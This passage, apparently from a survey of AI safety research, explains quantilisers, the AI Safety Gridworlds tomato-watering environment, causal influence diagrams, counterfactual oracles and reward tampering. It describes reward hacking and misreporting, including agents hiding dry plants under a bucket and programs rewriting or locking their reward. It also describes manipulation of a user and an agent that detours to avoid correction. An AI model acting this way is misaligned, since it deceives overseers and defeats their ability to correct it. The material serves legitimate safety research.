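Many learning algorithms already make random choices. An *ε-greedy* agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but takes a random action in a small fraction ε of cases. A *softmax* agent gives every action some probability, and gives more to those with higher estimates. Neither protects against corrupt reward as a quantiliser does. Suppose one of an agent's 100 actions leads to a state with a true reward of 0.99, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Both algorithms favour the 99 actions because of the higher observed reward, and their random choices also nearly always lead to the corrupt state, so they lose almost 0.99 per step. A quantiliser with a threshold of 0.5 chooses between the two states instead of the 100 actions, so it goes to the good state half the time and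 loses about 0.5 per step.

Picking at random among high-scoring policies fails for a similar reason. If there are a thousand ways of reaching one corrupt state, a thousand policies will score highly, and a random pick among them only determines how the agent gets there. Random choice protects an agent when the policies it picks from draw on different sources of reward. *Embedded Agency* raises the more general problem of where to get a trusted distribution to draw from.

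In most environments an agent cannot collect high reward by standing still, so the paper also defines a more general quantiliser. It first estimates the value of every fixed policy and how much of that value comes from each state. It then selects non-overlapping groups of states, each with a policy that earns at least δ from the group, where every state contributes at least an equal share of δ. Finally, it picks a state at random from all the groups and follows that group's policy. A policy that draws reward from many states is more likely to be chosen, and many of those states would have to be corrupt to spoil it.

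The regret of this agent is at most 1 − δ(1 − q/L), where L is now the number of states in all the groups together. If the agent has to spend much of its time travelling between rewarding states, only a δ near 0 will work, so the bound is close to 1 and guarantees little. The agent also can't be run on a real task, because it would have to evaluate every fixed policy, and even a grid of 25 cells with five actions allows about 3 × 10¹⁷ of them. Everitt and colleagues described the definition as purely theoretical and left a practical approximation to future research.

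### Twenty-five tiles

The experiment tested the simple quantiliser in a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9. Empty tiles gave 0.1, and walking into a wall gave 0. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and the task never restarted. The experiment compared Q-learning with ε = 0.1, softmax Q-learning, and quantilisers with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, where 0.8 is the theorem's recommended value, 1 − √(1/25). Each agent had 100 runs of one million steps.

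The table shows the average true reward. The last row is what an agent would earn by choosing one of the goal tiles or the corrupt tile with equal probability and staying on it; this figure does not come from the experiment.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
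| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| *Even choice (calculated)* | *0.45* | *0.60* | *0.72* |

Q-learning found the corrupt tile and stayed there apart from its random moves. With four goal tiles, its observed reward averaged 0.924, but its true reward averaged only 0.009. The quantiliser with δ = 0.8 had an average observed reward of 0.915 and an average true reward of 0.765. Its true reward varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.32, which is about what one would expect if roughly 85 of the 100 runs ended on a goal tile and the other 15 on the corrupt one.

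With a single goal tile, the same quantiliser earned only 0.049. The theorem gives no guarantee here because it assumes that good states are plentiful. At a threshold of 0.8, at least a fifth of the tiles, or five, must be worth 0.8 or more. Four goal tiles nearly meet this requirement. With only one, the list contains one good tile and one corrupt tile, and the agent can do no better than choose between them at random.

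The missing assumption explains a fall to about 0.45, but not to 0.049. An agent that chose evenly between two tiles would be very unlikely to pick the corrupt one in about 95 of 100 runs. The three thresholds should also have given the same result, since empty tiles read 0.1, below all of them. Evidently the program did not choose evenly, and Everitt and colleagues did not explain why. The results with two and four goal tiles are close to the calculated values, so they support the theorem better than the results with one.

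### The tomato garden

In November 2017, Leike, Martic and colleagues, including Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and Legg, published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments for safety problems. Each environment has a reward function that the agent observes and a hidden *performance function* that measures what the designers want. These correspond to observed and true reward. One environment is a grid version of the boat race, where the agent can collect points by stepping back and forth on one tile. Another, developed from a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord, lets the agent falsify its own observations.

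In this environment, the agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. Each plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step, so the agent has to keep making its rounds. Its reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered, while the performance function counts those that really are. If the agent steps onto the tile with a bucket, the bucket covers its head and it sees every plant as watered. Standing there gives it the maximum observed reward without any further watering.

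The bucket tile is a corrupt state in the CRMDP sense because it distorts the reward. But it also gives the agent a false picture of the plants, whereas in a CRMDP the agent always knows which state it is in.

Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network agents on the environment: Rainbow, an elaborate descendant of Q-learning, and A2C, which adjusts its policy directly. Each trained for one million steps in 20 runs, of which the researchers discarded the worst quarter. Both agents learned to collect high observed reward but scored poorly on performance, because they used the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes. The researchers did not blame the training, since neither algorithm has any way to handle a false observation. They had needed considerable tuning to get the agents to maximise the observed reward well.

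Leike and colleagues raised the objection that the test is unfair, because the agent cannot know that the bucket merely hides dry plants and doesn't turn on a sprinkler. They answered that designers' mistakes will put real agents in the same position. They cited decoupled feedback and quantilisation as signs of progress but tested neither in the garden. The simple quantiliser would not fit, because an agent cannot keep the tomatoes watered by staying in one state. Decoupled feedback would need someone to tell the agent about the bucket while it is standing elsewhere. They also suggested a similar approach, in which the agent asks people to evaluate hypothetical situations before it visits them. DeepMind researchers tested a related method, *decoupled approval*, in 2020.

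The environment is still in use. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version that showed the grid and the available actions but did not describe the goal. Over 50-step episodes, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden reward of 3.41. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, so it gained nothing from the bucket. Çağatan and Zhao considered GPT-5-mini's gap consistent with exploiting the observation channel. The scores alone do not establish that, since a model that did not know its task could also have wandered into the bucket. A2C and Rainbow, by contrast, had a million steps of training in which reward could lead them there.

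## 2018–2019: influence diagrams as a way to read off incentives

Quantilisation and the majority vote on decoupled feedback both depend on q, the largest possible number of corrupt states, which designers rarely know. For example, nobody can count the ways a household robot's reward might go wrong. The 2017 corruption function is also fixed, so it doesn't help a designer tell which of two designs gives the agent a reason to break its own sensor.

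In 2018 the research shifted from how much harm corrupted reward does to where the corruption can enter. Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) surveys research on controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. It lists several shortcuts open to an agent that maximises reward. The agent may corrupt the observations that its reward function evaluates, modify the function, hijack the reward signal, or, if it learns the function from people, corrupt the training data.

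In their June 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter arranged these shortcuts on a *causal graph*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The designer draws the agent and its surroundings, including any part of the agent that its own actions could change, and then examines each node in turn. For a function, such as the reward function, the designer asks whether it could be specified wrongly, whether it could receive misleading inputs, and whether the agent could modify it. They ask similar questions about signals and states. Pedro Ortega of DeepMind helped with the graphs and suggested developing a general method.

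In one hypothetical case, a program that looks after a computer system finds a variable in memory that matches its own reward almost perfectly. It raises the variable's value, then encrypts the system so that no one can lower it. The graph shows this as an arrow from the agent's action to the reward signal. If an agent sends itself a fake software update containing a new reward function, the arrow goes to the reward function. If a surveillance system rewarded for low crime blacks out its own cameras, the arrow goes to the observation.

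Such an arrow shows that the agent could interfere, but not whether it would gain by doing so, because an ordinary causal graph doesn't mark what the agent maximises or what it knows when it acts. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) write that Everitt's doctoral thesis and the June 2018 report both had to supplement their graphs with separate theorems for this reason. Their solution, first published in February 2019, was to add the missing information to the graph. In *Observation and Intervention Incentives in Causal Influence Diagrams*, a talk given in Cambridge that January, Everitt (2019) had already said that they wanted to determine from a diagram alone what a system would gain by observing and what it would gain by controlling.

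### Causal graphs and d-separation

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, and the arrows never form a loop. Everitt and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose treatment of causality has become largely standard. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm can prompt the security company to call:

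burglar → alarm ← earthquake
alarm → call

The arrows show which variables an intervention can affect. Setting off the alarm by hand may lead to a call, but it does not cause a burglary. The graph does not show how strong each influence is. A *model* adds this by giving each variable a probability distribution that depends on its *parents*, the nodes with arrows into it.

Even without the probabilities, the graph can show that one variable carries no information about another. The test is *d-separation*. It considers every path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and checks each stretch of three nodes along the path. There are three patterns:

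- In a *chain*, such as burglar → alarm → call, information passes unless the middle variable is already known. A call is evidence of a burglar, but it adds nothing for someone who knows whether the alarm rang.
- In a *fork*, the middle variable is a common cause. If the alarm also makes a dog bark, barking is evidence of a call, and again the connection disappears once the state of the alarm is known.
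- In a *collider*, such as burglar → alarm ← earthquake, the middle variable is a common effect. Here information passes only if the middle variable, or something downstream of it, is known.

The collider is the least intuitive. Suppose burglaries and earthquakes are independent, each has a 1 percent chance on a given night, and the alarm rings exactly when at least one of them happens. Learning of an earthquake then doesn't change the chance of a burglary. But if the alarm has rung, the chance of a burglary is about 50 percent, and learning of an earthquake brings it back down to 1 percent.

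A path is *active* if information can pass along all of it. Two variables are *d-connected* if there is an active path between them, and *d-separated* otherwise. Variables that are d-separated are independent given what is known, whatever the probabilities in the model. Variables that are d-connected are dependent for some choices of probabilities but not others. For example, an alarm has the same graph whether or not its battery is dead, but with a dead battery it no longer responds to what it is meant to detect.

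### Adding an agent to the graph

Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed *influence diagrams* to model decisions. An influence diagram has three types of node. *Decision nodes*, usually drawn as squares, are the agent's choices. *Utility nodes*, drawn as diamonds or octagons, are the quantities whose sum the agent maximises. All other variables are *chance nodes*. An arrow from a variable into a decision node, called an *information link*, means that the agent knows the variable when it chooses. In a *causal influence diagram*, all other arrows represent causal influence, whereas older work often required this only for the consequences of decisions.

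The model gives probabilities for everything except the decisions, whose probabilities come from the agent's policy π. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total utility V^π.

The running example of Everitt and colleagues is a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat, with the person's fitness as its utility. The right intake depends on physical activity, which the system cannot measure. It sees a step count from a fitness tracker and a rough estimate of walking distance, which the tracker works out from the step count alone. The diagram has these arrows:

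- physical activity → step count → estimated walking distance
- tracker firmware → step count
- physical activity → fitness
- calorie intake → fitness
- information links from step count and estimated walking distance to calorie intake

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person is equally likely to be active or inactive. The system recommends either a high or a low intake, and fitness is 1 if the recommendation suits the person and 0 otherwise. The step count indicates the right level of activity 80 percent of the time, and the estimated distance matches the step count 90 percent of the time.

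### What an agent gains by observing

An agent has an *observation incentive* for a variable X if its best achievable utility is strictly higher with an information link from X to the decision than without one:

V\*(with X → D) > V\*(without X → D)

D is the decision, and everything else the agent observes stays the same. Since the 1960s, decision theorists have used the name *value of information* for the gain from observing a variable before deciding. The DeepMind group later returned to that name, as Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* (2021). The definition covers only variables that the decision does not affect. For example, the system cannot learn the person's fitness before recommending the diet that influences it.

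The first criterion applies to diagrams with a single decision. The graph permits an observation incentive for a node X if and only if X is d-connected, given the decision and the agent's other observations, to some utility node that the decision can affect.

In the fitness example, the step count passes the test through the fork step count ← physical activity → fitness, because the system does not observe the person's activity. The system would be right 74 percent of the time with the estimated distance alone, and adding the step count raises this to 80 percent. Physical activity also passes, and observing it would raise accuracy to 100 percent. The estimated distance fails because its only path to fitness runs through the step count, and observing the step count blocks that path. The estimate would become useful if the system lost access to the step count.

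If the system does not know which firmware the tracker runs, the firmware passes too. Firmware and physical activity both affect the step count, which is therefore a collider, and the system knows its value. By itself, the firmware gives no information about how active a person is, but it affects how far the system should trust the count.

Everitt and colleagues interpret an incentive to observe something unobservable in two ways. The agent may try to infer it from what it can observe, as the system infers activity from steps. Or, since a diagram only approximates reality, the agent may find a way to observe it directly, like a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards.

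### Why the graph can rule out but not prove

If X fails the criterion, no choice of probabilities can create an incentive. Given everything else the agent observes, each option then has the same expected utility whatever value X takes, so an optimal policy can ignore X.

For a variable that meets the criterion, the proof constructs one set of probabilities under which the agent scores higher by observing it. In the simplest version with a collider, two fair coins S₀ and S₁ each come up +1 or −1. X shows the first coin, a second observation, O, shows the product S₀ × S₁, and the agent's utility is D × S₁, where D is also +1 or −1. An agent that sees both X and O chooses D = X × O, which equals S₁, and scores 1 every time. An agent that sees only O knows whether the coins match but not which way they fell, so it averages 0 whatever it does. Any graph that meets the criterion has paths on which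 the same construction works.

So a graph shows only that an incentive is possible, and the actual probabilities may not produce one. Suppose half the trackers run new firmware that is right 95 percent of the time and the rest run old firmware that is right 65 percent of the time. The average is still 80 percent. The system does best to follow the step count under either version, so knowing the version would not change its recommendation and has no value. It would have value if the old firmware were wrong more often than right, because the system could then reverse its recommendation for those trackers.

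Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that their criteria can overestimate incentives. They hoped to show that this is rare by adapting Christopher Meek's 1995 result that d-connected variables are dependent under almost all probabilities. The firmware example suggests that no such result can hold for observation incentives in general. An agent with only a few options benefits from evidence only if it is strong enough to change the agent's choice, and evidence that is much too weak will still be too weak after small changes in the numbers.

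### What an agent gains by controlling

The second question is which variables, besides its own decision, the agent would benefit from setting. Everitt and colleagues define control as a *soft intervention*, which can arbitrarily change how a variable depends on its parents. An agent has an *intervention incentive* on X if some soft intervention on X would strictly increase its best achievable utility. The group also returned to the older name, *value of control*, which earlier researchers had described as the most a decision maker should pay a wizard to control an uncertain variable.

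The criterion takes two steps:

1. Remove the information link from every observation that fails the observation criterion. An optimal decision need not depend on these observations, so no influence on them can matter.
2. In the graph that remains, look for a path from X to a utility node that follows the arrows all the way. The graph permits an intervention incentive on X if and only if there is one.

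In the fitness example, the first step removes the link from the estimated distance. No path then leads from the estimate to fitness, so a better estimate would have no value. Physical activity has a direct arrow to fitness. Making everyone active would raise the score from 0.8 to 1, because the high intake would then suit everybody.

The firmware and the step count affect fitness only through the recommendation, so the incentive to change them is to give the agent better information. An upgrade that made the count right 95 percent of the time would raise the score by 0.15. Forcing the count to a fixed number, such as 10,000 steps, would not help, because the count would no longer give the agent any information about the person. The definition therefore allows changes to how a variable responds to its causes, as well as fixed values.

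Observation and intervention incentives usually occur together, but not always. If the system knows the firmware, it has nothing to gain from learning about the engineer who designed the tracker, though it would benefit if that engineer had been more skilled. Conversely, the system would benefit from seeing dirty gym clothes, because they are evidence that someone has exercised, but dirtying the clothes some other way would not make anyone fitter.

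Researchers had already proved half of the observation criterion in 1998 and 2001. They showed that an agent can ignore observations that fail the test, and used this to speed up the search for good policies. Everitt and colleagues proved the other half and extended the question to variables that the agent cannot see. Nobody had previously published a graphical criterion for value of control.

An agent can have an intervention incentive on a variable it cannot influence. In a one-step Markov decision process, for example, the agent would often gain by changing the initial state, but that state is set before it acts. If a variable lies downstream of the decision, the incentive suggests that the agent may control it as an instrumental goal. If the variable is not downstream, the agent cannot influence it, provided the diagram is complete. But a designer's diagram may leave out some of the ways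 the agent can affect its environment. Certain sequences of button presses can make a Super Mario game run arbitrary code, and Everitt and colleagues noted that an agent could in principle use this to rewrite its reward. Because the definition did not separate what an agent would like to control from what it can control, the group added a narrower concept in 2020–2021.

### Two universities

Everitt and colleagues applied the observation criterion to a well-known dispute about discrimination. A 1975 study of graduate admissions at Berkeley found that the university admitted a higher proportion of male applicants than female applicants, but that women had applied to more competitive departments. Pearl argued that the university had not discriminated, because gender influenced admission only through the applicant's choice of department. His argument assumes that the university used that choice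 to fit the right number of students into each department.

A university could also use department choice to covertly admit fewer women, by lowering admission rates in the departments women prefer. Gender would still influence admission through department choice, as in Pearl's account, so a causal graph of the admissions process would look the same for both universities. An influence diagram distinguishes them by showing their objectives.

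Both universities care about student performance, and both see the applicant's department but not their gender. For the university that only wants to fill its departments properly, every path from gender to its utility runs through department choice. Knowing the department blocks these paths, so the university gains nothing from learning gender, whatever numbers the model uses. For the university with the covert aim, utility depends directly on gender. It may therefore be using department choice to infer gender, which could make it guilty of *disparate treatment*, the legal term for treating people differently because of a sensitive attribute.

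The conclusion that the first university has no incentive to guess gender depends on the diagram leaving out certain arrows. If biased marking lowered women's measured performance, for example, there would be another path from gender to the university's utility, and a university that cared only about performance could also gain by guessing gender. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged a different difficulty, that outsiders may be unable to find out what a university is aiming for. They compared this to the difficulty of labelling each causal path as fair or unfair, which another approach to fairness requires. The incentive approach is better suited to a machine learning system, because the people who train it know what objective they gave it and what information it receives.

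### Forecasts that make themselves true

A system that only answers questions can still change the world through its answers, although it seems safer than an agent that acts in the world. If a trusted system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and cause the bankruptcy. The system is then rewarded for a correct prediction.

Suppose the company has a 10 percent chance of failing if the system says nothing or predicts survival, but a 95 percent chance if it predicts bankruptcy. The system receives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Predicting survival earns 0.8 on average and predicting bankruptcy earns 0.9, so the system does better by predicting a bankruptcy that its own prediction would probably cause.

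In the diagram, the answer influences the state of the world, which influences the reward. Under the intervention criterion, the system may have an incentive to control the state of the world, and it can do so through its answer.

Stuart Armstrong had proposed the *counterfactual oracle* as a remedy in 2017. After the user submits a question, a biased coin decides what happens to the answer:

- In *read mode*, people read the answer, and the reward is 0 whether or not the answer is correct.
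- In *reward mode*, nobody reads the answer. Once the truth is known, a machine compares it with the answer and gives a reward of 1 or −1.

In read mode, the diagram has no arrows into the reward, so the system has no incentive to influence the world. In reward mode, the system has this incentive but cannot act on it, because no arrow runs from its answer to the world. In the example, its reward now depends only on a world where nobody hears the forecast, so predicting survival earns 0.8 and predicting bankruptcy earns −0.8.

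The result of the coin flip has to be hidden from the system until it has answered. Every answer gets the same reward in read mode, so if the mode were revealed earlier, the system would have no incentive to be accurate when people were relying on it. Leaving out the arrow in reward mode also assumes that people keep the answer unread, and a leak would restore the original problem. Even when the scheme works, the system forecasts what would happen if nobody read the forecast, which may differ from what happens once somebody acts on it.

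Everitt and colleagues presented the example as a cleaner way to reach known conclusions. It is a reasonable check on the method, since the criterion gave the same result that Armstrong had worked out by other means.

### Comparing safety frameworks

Proposals for safe AGI used different concepts and assumptions, so they were hard to compare. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, June 2019) represented the most prominent ones in a common notation, beginning with the Markov decision process. If the agent does not know the transition or reward function, the diagram has an additional hidden node for the unknown part, and past states and rewards become worth observing because they carry information about it. If the agent can change the reward function, the diagram needs a separate reward function node at each step. The group's diagrams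 of reward tampering started from this version.

Their most detailed comparison was between cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and *reward modelling*, in which the agent trains a model of the reward from human feedback while it acts. Both learn what a person wants from that person's behaviour, and the human action in one plays much the same role as the feedback in the other. But the arrows differ:

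| | Reward modelling | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| What the person contributes | Feedback, such as preferences, demonstrations or numerical rewards | Actions in an environment shared with the agent |
| What the contribution affects | Later rewards | The next state |
| How the person's preferences reach the reward | Through the feedback | Directly |
| Whether the agent sees its rewards | Yes | No, and it may never be sure how much it earned |

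In reward modelling, anything that distorts the feedback also distorts the reward. In CIRL, distorted evidence can give the agent a false belief about the reward but doesn't change the reward itself. Both sides in the earlier debate over CIRL agents and corruption were therefore partly right.

The other frameworks concern systems that answer questions. In ordinary supervised learning, the correct labels don't depend on the system's answers, so the diagram has no path from the answer through the world to the reward. Once trained, the system acts as if its answers had no effect, whether or not they do. Everitt and colleagues now represented the counterfactual oracle with one diagram instead of two. It shows the actual world alongside a second world in which nobody reads the answer, and the reward depends only on the second world.

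*Debate* is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check in time, such as what policy would give the earth a healthy climate in a hundred years. Two systems argue for their own proposals, and the one that convinces a person gets the reward. In the diagram, the reward depends on the person's judgement and not on the policy's outcome, so training doesn't need to wait a century, but the winning answer may be wrong. In *iterated distillation and amplification*, weaker systems answer simpler parts of a hard question, a person combines their answers, and a stronger system learns to give the combined answer directly. The process repeats with the stronger system. In *comprehensive AI services*, Eric Drexler's proposal, many narrow services use each other's output, so the diagram has a separate decision and utility for each service and none for the whole.

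The comparison mostly restated existing arguments in a shared form. Its reading of incentives was also informal in places. The criteria published in February 2019 were proved only for diagrams with one decision, so they did not cover a Markov decision process, which has a decision at every step, or a debate, which has two agents with opposed goals. The February paper announced a second part on these cases. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues still listed the extension to several decisions and several agents as work in progress.

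### What the diagrams leave out

A diagram can only show an incentive if the modeller has included the relevant variables. Everitt and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary diagram of a Markov decision process can hide the reward function inside the state node, so the modeller has to split that node to see any incentive to influence the reward function. A diagram with every variable would be unreadable, though, and they left the reward model itself out of their diagram of reward modelling to keep it simple. In the February paper, they hoped for more systematic principles of modelling, and suggested repeating the analysis on several possible graphs when the right one is uncertain.

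The diagrams also describe an ideal agent that makes the best possible decision and knows the probabilities in its model. Everitt and colleagues called perfect rationality almost always unrealistic, but defended the assumption much as Everitt and Hutter had defended their Bayesian agents. They added that an agent's incentives often depend as much on its beliefs as on the facts. The criteria also assume that the agent evaluates its options by what they cause, but some agents reason in other ways. Decision trees are better suited than influence diagrams to cases where one event determines which variables exist later.

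A further difficulty is that systems receive no reward once they have finished training and are in use, so their utility is, in the words of the June paper, "a kind of fiction". Everitt and colleagues replied that such a system still acts as if it were maximising the reward it had during training, and that treating it as an agent is justified if this predicts its behaviour well. But a system that learned habits which merely coincided with reward during training may behave quite differently in a new situation, and its diagram would not show this.

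Other researchers soon found a limit in the notation. *Indifference methods* adjust an agent's reward so that the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing some event, such as its own shutdown. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) contains a diagram of an agent with a safety layer that also fits the same agent without the layer, because the arrows show which variables influence the reward but not the formula that combines them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an attempt to draw indifference methods as influence diagrams, which began in the second half of 2019 in response to the June paper and proved much harder than expected. The diagrams from 2020 showed the methods in action, but the structure of the graph did not represent them.

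## 2019–2021: agents that change their own reward function

In an August 2019 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and Hutter used influence diagrams to study when an agent gains by changing its own reward function. The fixed corruption function of 2017 could not represent such changes. Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna joined as authors for the revised version, which the philosophy journal *Synthese* published in 2021.

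### Tampering, gaming and correction

Everitt and colleagues divided reward corruption by cause. An agent *games* its reward function when it exploits a mistake in the function, as the boat did in the lagoon. *Reward tampering* occurs when the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. A tampering agent changes its objective to match the current state of the world. For example, instead of pushing a diamond into the goal area, it could alter the program so that an empty goal area scores as a full one.

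Users and accidents can also change reward functions. The definition depends on who or what started the change, so it covers only *inappropriate* influence by the agent. Whether influence is inappropriate can be a matter of judgement when the agent works through a person. In one hypothetical case, a robot finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds, so it assures its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy great comfort in the afterlife. The user then asks for rocks because of what the robot said.

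The 2019 version distinguished tampering with the reward function, with the feedback that trains it, and with the data it receives. The 2021 version merged the first two into *reward-function tampering* and kept *input tampering* separate, because it needs a different remedy.

Everitt and colleagues expected a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences against tampering, such as isolating or encrypting the reward function. They therefore looked for ways to change what the agent maximises so that it would have no reason to tamper even if it could.

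### Two tiles in the grid

Their running example is still the grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds, but two tiles now stand for the parameters of the program that computes the reward. The reward at step t is

R = Θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area)

Each parameter is +1 or −1 and flips when the agent stands on its tile. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the *intended reward function* has Θ_diamond = +1 and Θ_rock = −1. The *implemented reward function* uses the parameters' current values.

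The grid contains one diamond and three rocks. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and the goal area has room for everything. An agent that brings in the diamond at step 11 and leaves the rocks alone earns 1 at each of the remaining 90 steps, for a total of 90. Another agent flips the rock tile first, brings in the diamond at step 21, and adds the rocks at steps 31, 41 and 51. It earns 80 + 70 + 60 + 50 = 260, but the intended reward function gives this plan 80 − 180 = −100. A standard reinforcement learner that knows about both plans prefers the second, so it sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything.

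The mathematical model is a Markov decision process with a *modifiable reward function*. Its state has two parts. Sₜ records the positions of the agent, the rocks and the diamonds, and Θₜ records the reward parameters. The observed reward is R(Sₜ; Θₜ), so Θₜ determines how the program scores Sₜ. In the influence diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects, the agent's action A₁ reaches the next reward in two ways:

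A₁ → S₂ → R₂
A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

Pushing a diamond uses the path through S₂, and flipping a tile uses the path through Θ₂. Because the agent can raise its observed reward by influencing Θ₂, tampering is an instrumental goal unless the reward function already gives every state the maximum reward. The analysis applies to agents that maximise reward, and some researchers later denied that trained systems do this.

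### Scoring the future with the present reward function

The remedy changes one index in the formula. Let k be the step at which the agent is choosing, and t any later step. A standard agent predicts how the states and the parameters will develop, and maximises the sum of

R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

An agent that uses *current-reward-function optimisation* maximises the sum of

R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

This agent simulates the same futures but scores them all with the reward function in place when it chooses. With Θ_diamond = +1 and Θ_rock = −1, the honest plan scores 90 and the tampering plan scores −100. The agent can still predict that flipping the tile will make the program output larger numbers, but those numbers no longer affect its choice. It also cannot gain by changing Θₖ, because that value is already fixed when it acts.

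For this to work, the agent has to be able to compute the reward of a state it is only imagining. Everitt and colleagues call this *query access* to the reward function. In the grid, the designers would give the agent the reward formula and tell it which tiles hold the parameters. Query access is often feasible, since most reward functions are programs, but the program has to accept states in the agent's own representation. Query access is a form of decoupled feedback, because the agent learns a state's reward without visiting it. It may also speed up learning, since the agent only has to learn how its environment behaves.

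Planning with a model does not by itself give an agent the same protection. Many agents that plan this way learn to predict rewards from the rewards they have received. If such an agent crosses the rock tile a few times and then earns +1 for a rock, a good model will learn the connection between the tile and the reward, and the agent will start planning to use the tile. Until then, its predicted rewards may match those of the current reward function.

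Some users may want the agent to follow its *initial* reward function throughout. The agent would then need a record of that function, which its actions might also alter. The analysis is therefore much the same, with the agent's current memory of the initial function in place of the current function.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Schmidhuber's self-rewriting program of 2003 already evaluated any new goal by the old one. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued informally that intelligent systems in general will protect their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions pursue it too. Hibbard turned one version of this argument into a proposition. His agent evaluates possible changes with its present utility function and makes a change only if it brings a strict gain, because Hibbard saw no reason for the effort otherwise. Such an agent never changes its utility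 function.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) strengthened the result in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of utility function for its next step. The agent can turn itself into anything at any time. This exaggerates what real agents can do, but a proof that such an agent won't modify itself also covers less capable agents.

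Their example of what can go wrong is a chess program that submits its moves as text. It discovers that the interface also accepts a command that makes its utility function always return 1. After issuing the command, it only has to prevent anyone from restoring the old function.

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (2016) concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent evaluates plans with its current utility function and anticipates how a modification would change its later behaviour. For such an agent, *every* optimal policy is essentially free of self-modification. Hibbard had shown only that one such policy exists, so he had not ruled out equally good policies that do modify the agent.

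To express the requirement about later behaviour, they defined two ways of predicting the future. A *realistic* prediction assumes that the modified agent will choose the later actions, while an *ignorant* prediction assumes that the original policy will. Everitt and Hutter later expressed this distinction in causal notation in their June 2018 report, where do(πₜ = π) sets the agent's policy to π at step t but lets later events change it, and do(πₜ:∞ = π) fixes it at π from step t onward. The report now includes a note that the 2019 paper supersedes it.

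The names changed with nearly every publication:

| | Scoring with the present function | Agent that anticipates changes in itself | Agent that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Using the current utility function | Realistic | Ignorant |
| 2018 | Simulation optimisation | Corruption aware | Corruption unaware |
| August 2019 | Current-RF optimisation | TI-aware | TI-unaware |
| 2021 | Current-RF optimisation | TI-considering | TI-ignoring |

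RF stands for reward function and TI for *time-inconsistency*, a side effect of current-reward-function optimisation. Plainer names for the two kinds of agent are *change-considering* and *change-ignoring*.

### An agent at odds with its later self

Suppose the implemented reward function rewards both rocks and diamonds until step 50 and only diamonds after that. An agent that always uses the current function may spend the first half of the episode pushing rocks into the goal area and the second half pushing them out to make space for diamonds. Each choice is best under the reward function in force at the time, but the agent undoes its own work. This behaviour is time-inconsistent, like that of a person who sets an early alarm at night and switches it off in the morning.

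Everitt and colleagues represent this as a game with a separate player for each time step, each with its own reward function. The player at step k has to predict what its successors will do, and the two kinds of agent differ in how they predict it.

A change-considering agent plans by *backwards induction*. It starts with the last decision of the episode and works out the best action for every possible state and parameter setting. It then moves back one step and does the same, taking the later choices as given, until it reaches the present. A change-ignoring agent compares whole policies. It simulates each policy to the end of the episode, as if that policy would choose every later action, and scores the result with Θₖ.

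The two agents behave differently if the implemented reward function is wrong and someone is about to correct it. Suppose an engineer has swapped the parameters, so that Θ_diamond = −1 and Θ_rock = +1. The user will correct them when the agent reaches the user. The direct route to the rocks passes the user at step 11, and a detour that avoids the user adds 10 steps.

- The change-considering agent foresees that after a meeting it would bring in the diamond instead, by step 21. By its present reward function, that outcome is worth −80. If it takes the detour, it can bring in the rocks at steps 31, 41 and 51, which is worth 70 + 60 + 50 = 180. It therefore avoids the user and gathers rocks.
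- The change-ignoring agent expects to go on gathering rocks whatever happens. It values the direct route at 80 + 70 + 60 = 210 and the detour at 180, so it takes the direct route. The user corrects the parameters at step 11, and the agent brings in the diamond by step 21.

The standard agent flips the diamond tile, so that both parameters are again +1. If it can also stay away from the user and keep to the earlier timetable, the totals for this invented episode are:

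| Agent | Behaviour | Observed reward | Reward by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything | 260 | −100 |
| Change-considering | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | 180 | −180 |
| Change-ignoring | Meets the user and gathers the diamond | 80 | 80 |

The change-considering agent serves the user even worse here than the standard agent does. It protects its current reward function, including the engineer's mistake, although it does not replace that function with an easier one.

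The influence diagram locates the cause in the path

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

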